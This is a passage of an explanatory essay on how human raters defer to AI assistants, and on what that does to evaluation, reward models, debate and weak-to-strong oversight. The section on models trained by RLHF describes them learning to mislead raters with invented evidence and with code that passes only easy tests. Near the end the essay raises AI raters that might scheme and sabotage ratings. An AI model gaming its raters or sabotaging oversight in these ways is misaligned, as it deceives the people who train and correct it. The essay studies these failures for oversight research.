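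Screeners judged some entries alone and others with recommendations from GPT-4, depending on random assignment. Some recommendations gave only a pass or fail on each of five criteria, and others included written reasons. Three criteria were mostly factual, such as whether the product had reached the prototype stage. The other two were matters of opinion, such as whether the entry was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time. The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched the AI's.

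| The AI's recommendation | No AI | Bare recommendation | With written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a matter of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Adding written reasons to a recommendation made no significant difference to agreement on factual failures, but it raised agreement on matters of opinion by about 12 points. Experts were influenced as much as students on both kinds of failure. Their expertise may have been limited, since the researchers defined it by a connection with MIT Solve, but they might well do such screening in practice.

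The increase in agreement was probably not an improvement, because the evidence suggests that the reasons didn't teach screeners anything about the entries. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later report on the experiment, found that screeners made better choices with either kind of AI help than without AI, but did no better with written reasons than with bare recommendations. It also found signs that the reasons led screeners to reject promising but unconventional entries more often.

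Lane and colleagues describe GPT-4's reasons as plausible text that the model produced along with its recommendation. The reasons were not a record of how it had reached a decision. A screener could check a claim that an entry had no prototype by looking for one in the application. It is much less clear how they could check a well-phrased paragraph about an entry's poor quality, and under time pressure they may have had to judge it mainly by its fluency.

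Mouse tracking offers some support for this. When the AI failed an entry on a factual criterion and gave reasons, screeners who clicked around the application more were more likely to overrule it. No such link appeared when the AI failed an entry on a matter of opinion. The clicking may not have caused the disagreement, since screeners who already doubted the AI had more reason to check the application.

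### Critics

A critic is an assistant that points out faults in an answer. As Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) showed that criticisms written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries and in computer code. The critics also made up problems. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but also gave answers that were harder to criticize.

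Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT, developed by McAleese and colleagues, did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A rater can test a criticism such as the one about "/safedir2" by trying the path, but doesn't have to. A rater who marks down an answer because CriticGPT criticized it has deferred to CriticGPT, even if the criticism was right.

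Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps, using AI models in place of human raters. One model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A second copy of the model acted as critic and could agree or disagree, giving reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the researchers ran open consultancy, in which the judge heard only from the proposer. In both setups, the judge could see the whole problem and solution, so the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal. Earlier debate experiments had found clearer benefits when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see.

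The researchers measured success by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from scoring well by accepting everything. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect solutions. Each F1 score combines the share of such solutions that the judge identified with the share of those identifications that were right. If 70% of solutions are correct and a judge accepts them all, its accuracy is 70%, but its macro-F1 is about 0.41 because its F1 score for incorrect solutions is zero.

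The table gives the change in macro-F1, in percentage points, when a critic joined the proposer. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) also uses a review of the transcripts to report how often the judges did their own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
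|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic made a significant difference in the first three pairings, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. They did so 7 to 10 percentage points less often, and rejected right solutions about as often as before. In the last two pairings, the critic made no significant difference. Judges there tended to summarize what the critic said instead of testing it, and the gpt-oss judge checked far fewer of its verdicts with a critic than without one, so the critic's help seems to have replaced checking there when it could have prompted it.

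### A tree that can't exist

One of the programming problems shows what a useful criticism looks like. The program receives two numbers, n and s, and must build a tree, a diagram in which a single point at the top branches into points below it. Each point has a subtree, made up of that point and everything beneath it. The tree must have n points in total, and the number of points in each subtree, added up over all the subtrees, must equal s. If no such tree exists, the program must report that.

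The smallest possible total comes from a star, in which every other point hangs directly from the top one. The top point's subtree has size n, and each of the n − 1 others has size 1, so the total is

n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1.

The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was less than n, so with three points it would accept a request for a total of 3, even though the smallest possible total is 5.

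Without a critic, the judge accepted this program after working through the problem's sample inputs and one trivial case. None of these inputs could have exposed the mistake, although the neat table of results made the work look like checking. The critic pointed out the minimum of 2n − 1 and gave a failing case. The judge then derived the minimum itself, traced an input with n = 3 and s = 3, and rejected the program.

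The judge could settle the matter by confirming one small claim, without taking the critic's word for anything or being good enough at programming to solve the problem alone. The hard part was knowing which case to try. A human novice might manage the check itself, since adding up 3, 1 and 1 takes no programming skill.

A critic can supply that case and still fail to convince the judge. In a problem given to the gpt-oss pair, the proposer's program worked for every n from 1 upward but printed 4 when n was 0. The critic correctly pointed to n = 0. The judge drew up another table, whose row for n = 0 cited a special rule that the program didn't contain, and confidently dismissed the objection. Reading three more lines of code would have been enough to confirm that the critic was right.

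### How far the debate results reach

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's objections as claims to verify. In their experiments, either both conditions were met or neither was, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The pairings that benefited were also the most capable ones. The size of the benefit also depended on the instructions, and with a simpler prompt for the judge, the larger Qwen pair's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

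Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later exchanges between proposer and critic, the judges in the three successful pairings reached the same verdict as they had with the full exchange 94% to 99% of the time. Further argument may matter more for weaker judges or during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate to train models on feedback from an AI judge, and found that an extra rebuttal helped a deliberately weakened judge more than the ordinary one. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the ordinary judge was without it.

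These results don't measure how human raters behave. A person may trace code less carefully than a language model, or be better at noticing that a table refers to a missing rule. In the study by Jain and colleagues, human raters gained nothing from seeing two opposing arguments, and in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, arguments for both sides helped only when the model's preferred answer was wrong. But those displays always included an argument for the wrong answer. A critic that is free to agree can object only to answers it judges to be wrong, and no experiment here has compared such a critic with open consultancy using human raters.

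### Answering before seeing the advice

These designs all change what the assistant shows. A developer can also make raters commit to an answer before they see any advice. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca and colleagues, *To trust or to think*, for evidence that such "cognitive forcing" can reduce over-reliance. In interviews after the experiment at MIT Solve, several of the screeners told Lane and colleagues that they would have liked to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's.

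The idea is that someone who has already called a sentence false will notice when the assistant calls it true, and have a reason to look again. Anna would at least have to read the sentence. But if a rater knows nothing about the subject, their first answer is a guess, and comparing it with the assistant's verdict doesn't help them tell which is right.

Experiments show that answering before seeing the AI's advice isn't enough to prevent deference. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, everyone judged the hotel reviews first, but those who then saw only the AI's prediction were almost as likely to switch to it when it was wrong as when it was right. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers also gave a first estimate, yet they still grew more confident in the wrong answers. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately,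 so answering first may still have prevented some deference.

The experts who rated teaching videos for Dong and colleagues did better. They had also answered first, and they objected to planted errors far more often than to sound scores. They caught 51% of undeserved praise and 40% of undeserved criticism. They had teaching experience and had watched the videos closely, so they had something to compare the AI's scores with.

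On the scores the researchers hadn't altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on the five-point scale after they saw the AI's comments. This drop overstates how much the comments helped, because the researcher who settled the correct scores had also read them. The improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points when measured against the experts' own first ratings. Dong and colleagues had no group that rated the videos twice without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look.

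One video shows why AI advice can be useful even after raters have given a first answer. It explained meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of division. Cells copy their DNA before division begins. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one had remarked that they didn't know enough biology to judge. Giving a first answer protects a rater's independent judgment, but that judgment may be wrong. Here the AI caught the mistake, and its specific objection gave the experts something they could look up.

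Some developers already work in this order. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language-learning company Duolingo labels sentences by what they reveal about the speaker. For example, "My wife is smart" suggests an adult. The main annotators decide without seeing a language model's answer. A senior expert then reviews some of the cases where the model disagrees, and changes the annotator's label only if there is clear evidence against it. Gao and colleagues chose this order to keep the model from influencing the annotators, but didn't test it against the alternative.

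A rater's recorded first answer is useful to a developer even if the rater later defers, because it shows where an independent person disagreed with the assistant. In the earlier example, the assistant is right 85% of the time, the novice is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. They would disagree on 430 of 1,000 items, including 90 of the 150 that the assistant gets wrong. If the developer sent those disagreements to a specialist, the specialist would review 43% of the items and could catch 60% of the assistant's errors. With first answers from experts who are right 80% of the time, there would be 290 disagreements, including 120 of the errors. If the novice saw the assistant's verdict first and copied it three times in four, their disagreements would include only about 22 of the errors.

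## What does deference do to training and oversight that rely on weak raters?

When raters defer, their labels move toward the assistant's answers. A developer who treats those labels as independent human judgment will then overrate any model that answers like the assistant. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this with 410 crowdworkers who made over 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, the workers read 200 quotations from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. They marked which of 20 themes each quotation contained, such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labeled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

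Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw the themes GPT-4 had picked, either listed under the quotation or already highlighted on the form. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's themes without suggestions and 81% to 87% with suggestions.

Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against both sets of human labels, using an F1 score for each theme, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, but its average score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the human labels came from people who had seen its list of suggestions. On the theme "health education and support", it rose from 0.20 to 0.76. In a smaller trial with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, that model's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

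The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude about the conversations. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for vaccination when people labeled alone, with 4 of the 200 quotations. The count rose to 19 when they saw GPT-4's list.

These themes are partly a matter of interpretation, so the experiment can't show that the labels got worse. Twenty themes are a lot to keep in mind, and the list may have reminded people of some they would have missed. People who saw suggestions spent longer on each quotation than people who didn't, partly because they had an extra question to answer, and failed attention checks no more often, so they weren't simply clicking through. But nobody can tell from the labels how much of the increase came from reminders and how much from deference. A developer who wants to know how good a model is should therefore grade it against labels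 from people who haven't seen its answers.

### Why agreement misleads

Developers often treat agreement among raters as a sign of reliable labels, but raters who have all seen the same advice may agree for that reason alone. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small pilot. The researchers had ChatGPT write a critique, without a score, of one paper that a machine-learning conference had rejected. Four people with backgrounds in AI research read the critique and scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 out of 10. The conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

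The pilot had one paper, four newcomers and no comparison group. The original reviewers had also written full reviews, while only two of the newcomers opened the paper. Wang and colleagues suggest that a long list of strengths and weaknesses may have pulled everyone toward the middle of the scale. If so, raters can converge even when the assistant gives no verdict to copy. Wang and colleagues stress that agreement doesn't show a review is correct.

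Taking a majority vote doesn't solve the problem. Suppose five raters judge a yes/no item independently and each is right with probability p. The majority is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵,

which is 84% when p is 70%. Now give all five the same assistant, and suppose that each copies it 75% of the time. When the assistant is wrong, each rater is then right with probability 0.25 × 0.70, or 17.5%. Putting 0.175 into the formula gives a majority that is right only about 4% of the time. The table assumes that the assistant is right on 85% of items.

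| | Five raters alone | Five raters who defer 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Majority right, all items | 84% | 85% |
| Majority right, assistant right | 84% | 99.6% |
| Majority right, assistant wrong | 84% | 4% |
| All five agree | 17% | 63% |
| All five agree on a wrong answer | 0.2% | 5.7% |

A developer who looked at overall accuracy and agreement would prefer the right-hand column. In 1,000 items, though, the raters working alone would outvote about 126 of the assistant's 150 errors, while those who defer would outvote about six. The deferring raters would also agree unanimously on about 57 wrong answers, compared with two or three for those working alone.

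Hiring more raters makes this worse. With 11 raters instead of five, the majority is right 92% of the time if they judge independently, but on only 0.6% of the assistant's errors if they defer. Adding raters makes the majority more likely to choose whatever answer a single rater is most likely to give. On the assistant's errors, that is the wrong answer whenever these raters copy the assistant on more than about 29% of items.

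Even without an assistant, raters aren't fully independent, since some items are hard for everyone. Voting raised the accuracy of unaided raters in the study by Jain and colleagues by less than six points, whereas five fully independent raters would have gained about 15. Voting can still help when raters share an assistant's evidence. In a later experiment on the sentences where the assistant had low confidence, raters who saw its quotations but not its verdict were right 75.1% of the time individually and 84.5% by majority.

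### From labels to a reward model

A reward model trained on these labels will learn the assistant's mistakes along with everything else. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that work on reward models usually assumes, often without saying so, that human labels follow the standard formula linking preferences to scores. Turned around, that formula gives the difference in score that a reward model will learn from a given pattern of choices. If raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability P, then

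r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

Suppose output A is sound and output B relies on a source that doesn't exist. If careful experts chose A 95% of the time, a reward model trained on their choices would score A 2.94 points higher than B. If raters chose A 70% of the time, the gap would be only 0.85 points. Random mistakes narrow the gap without reversing it, and a developer can make up for them with more data.

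Now suppose the assistant always misses invented sources and prefers B. Raters who copy it 75% of the time will choose A only 17.5% of the time, and the reward model will score B higher by 1.55 points. More data from the same raters would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it. The reward model ranks B above A when raters copy the assistant's mistake more than about 29% of the time, the same point at which the majority vote switches to B.

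The damage then spreads beyond the items that people rated, because a reward model learns which features of an answer go with a high rating. If raters have followed the assistant in approving neat but invented references, the reward model may come to favor neat references in general. Reinforcement learning then makes the overseen model more likely to write them, in answers that no rater will see. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the preferences, which leads to the same result in fewer steps.

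If the assistant is a copy of the overseen model, training rewards the model for mistakes it already makes. If the developer then builds the next assistant from the newly trained model, that assistant will be even less likely to flag those mistakes.

The obvious way to detect bias in AI labels is to compare them with human labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the AI's preferences and people's. The comparison works only if the people haven't seen the AI's labels. If they have copied them, the measured bias will be close to zero however wrong the AI is.

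### Models that learned to convince raters

A model in training can also learn to exploit whatever its raters fail to check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this. The raters had no AI assistant and too little time. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge a program.

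After training, people approved the models' work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, although the models had hardly become more accurate. When an answer about a story was wrong, raters accepted it about 24 points more often than before, and when a program was wrong, 18 points more often. The story model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model had learned to write code that passed the simple tests raters tried, but failed harder ones. (Wen and colleagues had rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests, in imitation of what raters do.)

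Later work casts serious doubt on part of this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll went through the experiment's code and found that it had cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model hadn't seen the story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it against the story.

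They then repeated the training for one of the three set-ups with a newer model, and let both models read the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. Wen and colleagues defended the missing text as realistic, because people with little time can't check long documents either. The reanalysis didn't repeat the human ratings or rerun the programming task, so those results are in doubt but not disproved.

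The original experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. But together the two studies suggest how training is affected when an evaluator can't check answers. Training produced better arguments but no better answers when the reward model had only the argument, and it produced better answers when the reward model could compare the argument with the story. The trained model could also read the story in the second case, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reward model alone. A rater who defers to an assistant's summary is in much the same position as a reward model without the story.

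### Models that make the same mistakes

Deferring to an assistant would do less harm if the assistant rarely shared the overseen model's mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models do. Simple agreement is a poor measure, because two accurate models will agree most of the time even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. On yes/no questions, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82%. Goel and colleagues therefore use the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

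similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models agreed on 94% of the questions, their similarity would be (0.94 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.67. Independent models score 0. The full measure also accounts for how confident the models are and whether they choose the same wrong answer.

Among 130 models from different developers, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same, and also found that models from the same developer shared more mistakes. Raters are therefore better off with an assistant from another company than with a copy of the model they are rating, but the advantage may shrink as both models improve. The models tested are now old, and the tests used multiple-choice questions, so the trend may not hold for current models or long answers.

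Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

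Using a panel of different models has limited benefit because the models tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If three equally good forecasters have errors with a correlation of c, averaging their forecasts leaves (1 + 2c)/3 of a single forecaster's squared error. That is 85% for the three models, and 47% for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

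### What each scheme needs from its weak evaluator

Assisted human feedback depends the most on the rater, because nothing else in the scheme would catch the assistant's mistakes. If raters defer to the assistant, the developer is training on AI feedback labeled as human feedback.

People can improve AI labels by reviewing and correcting them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how a team built a large set of preference data, labels corrected this way matched an original set of human labels better than AI labels alone did. Reviewers' attitudes toward AI also seem to matter. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators with a lower opinion of AI were more accurate because they let fewer of its wrong labels stand. That finding covers only the minority of annotators who answered the survey about attitudes.

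Recursive reward modeling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, repeats assisted feedback in stages. People first train a model on a task they can judge. That model then helps them judge a harder task, and their feedback trains a second model, which helps with a harder task still. Each stage needs raters who can notice when the previous stage's model is wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each round of training adds new errors on 5% of judgments and that raters catch half of the errors inherited from earlier rounds. The error rate then levels off at about 10%. If raters catch none, it reaches about 25% after five rounds and keeps rising. This contrast doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A developer who checked only the first stage, where people can judge the work unaided, would not see the errors accumulate.

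In debate, two models disagree, so the judge can't simply adopt the AI's answer. The judge must be able to settle the point that decides the dispute, such as whether a quotation is real or whether a program fails on a particular input. A judge who doesn't check will tend to side with whichever model argues better. Training on those verdicts rewards the models for arguing well, which favors true claims only if they are easier to argue for. The experiments with AI judges fit this, since a critic helped only where judges tested its objections. Debate also relies on one model noticing the other's mistake. Two copies of the same model may both miss it, in which case the judge won't know to check for it.

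Weak-to-strong training instead uses the weak evaluator's labels, mistakes included. Goel and colleagues describe the original experiments by Burns and colleagues, in which a larger model trained on a small model's labels became more accurate than the small one. Goel and colleagues repeated this with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The stronger models started at 75.1% accuracy, and their weak supervisors averaged 79.2%. Training on the supervisors' labels raised the stronger models to 82.5%, while correct labels would have raised them to 86.3%.

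The student improves because the supervisor's labels draw out knowledge it already has and add some information it lacks. On questions where the supervisor was wrong but a student trained on correct labels would have been right, the student got 71.9% right, so it avoided most of the supervisor's mistakes on them. It got 42.2% right on questions where the supervisor was right but a student trained on correct labels would have been wrong. The improvement was larger on tasks where the supervisor and student made different mistakes.

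Deference removes that difference when a human supervisor labels the data with help from an assistant much like the student and mostly copies its answers. The supervisor's own mistakes might have been noise that the student could learn to ignore. The assistant's mistakes are ones the student already makes, so the labels reinforce them. In the extreme case, the student trains on its own answers. Nobody has run this experiment with people as supervisors, but this outcome follows from the pattern that Goel and colleagues found.

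### If the assistant is better, why not defer?

A rater who knows less than the assistant and has no other evidence will be right more often if they copy its answer. People also seem fairly sensible about when to check. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described checking AI output more closely when the stakes were high, and less closely when they were short of time or confident in the AI, though some had also stopped checking without noticing. This raises the question of what is wrong with deference, and why a developer shouldn't replace the raters with the AI's verdicts.

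The best strategy for each rater isn't the best one for the developer. Suppose an assistant is right 85% of the time and five independent raters are each right 70% of the time. Each rater would be more accurate by copying the assistant. But if the raters judge alone, the developer can combine their five verdicts with the assistant's. By Bayes' rule, a verdict from a source that is right with probability p should carry a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 1.73 for the assistant and 0.85 for each rater. The developer should therefore follow the assistant unless at least four of the five raters disagree with it.

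Over 1,000 items, this rule corrects about 79 of the assistant's 150 errors and overturns about 26 of its correct verdicts, for an accuracy of 90.3%. The assistant alone scores 85%, and so do five raters who always copy it. A developer who pays each rater for individual accuracy rewards copying, and so loses those five points.

How much raters can add depends on their accuracy. Five raters who were right 55% of the time could not outweigh this assistant even if all five disagreed with it. Five who were right 70% of the time would stop being useful once the assistant was right more than about 98.6% of the time. Raters also add less when they make the same mistakes as the assistant. Jain and colleagues gained less than two points by using unaided raters' verdicts where their assistant was unsure.

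So the objection is partly right. If raters are going to defer anyway, AI verdicts alone are cheaper and just as good, and the developer at least knows they come from an AI. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, cites earlier work warning that mandatory human oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) goes further and calls approval without comprehension meaningless. It also argues that the volume of AI output will overwhelm reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. If so, even raters who are able to evaluate the output will often lack the time.

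But AI raters share many mistakes with the models they judge, and some are unreasonably strict. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analyzed 4,551 judgments by AI overseers of work that had to comply with a set of rules. When the work came with an elaborate record of how it was done, some overseers confidently rejected correct work, though they didn't miss more errors. In the peer-review pilot, ChatGPT found faults in all four human reviews and none in its own critique. This is only one case, but a developer would want someone other than ChatGPT to check its critiques.

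### Reasons for keeping people

Jain and colleagues expect that people will still be needed even if AI raters become better overall. One of their three reasons is that people may keep some abilities that AI lacks, so a model that learns to exploit an AI rater's weaknesses may not also get past a person. One objection is that the list of things people do better is getting shorter, and Jain and colleagues themselves call the benefit of combining people and AI a moving target. Deference is a more immediate problem for the argument, because if the person copies the assistant, a trick that gets past the assistant also gets past the person.

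The argument from values doesn't depend on people being more capable. Whether an action fits human values depends on what people value, so people are by definition the authority on questions of preference. Those values also change, and an AI would have to consult people about entirely new situations.

Even if an AI could predict what a committee of people would decide, and its predictions were used without convening the committee, somebody would still have to ask people to find out whether the predictions were right. A harder objection to answer is that any particular group's verdict is an unreliable standard, because people are inconsistent and their answers depend on how a question is put and what they have recently read. Deference makes this problem worse. The crowdworkers who labeled the New York conversations accepted most of GPT-4's suggestions on questions of interpretation, where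 no answer key could have shown that anything had changed. A developer who asked people for their values in the same way might collect the assistant's values instead.

The third reason for using human raters is that a capable AI rater might scheme, meaning that it secretly pursues its own aims, and sabotage the ratings. People can do this too, but institutions have long experience of guarding against dishonest people. This could instead be a reason to build better safeguards for AI raters, and human raters may cost too much to be the main safeguard. But even if the argument for human raters is sound, it supports only raters who check what an AI assistant tells them. Raters who defer to a dishonest assistant would be unlikely to catch its sabotage, and their approval would make the sabotage harder to suspect.

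Jain and colleagues accept that if AI alone keeps outperforming people with AI, there will be little reason to keep people in most decisions. They also expect the human role to change. Instead of rating individual answers, people might train the AI raters, test them, or write their rules, as in Constitutional AI, where a model gives feedback based on written principles. People would then have far fewer judgments to make and more time for each, but they will probably have AI help with those too. Someone who approves a rule drafted by AI because it reads well has deferred just as Anna did about strawberries, and any mistake in the rule will affect every answer the AI raters judge by it.
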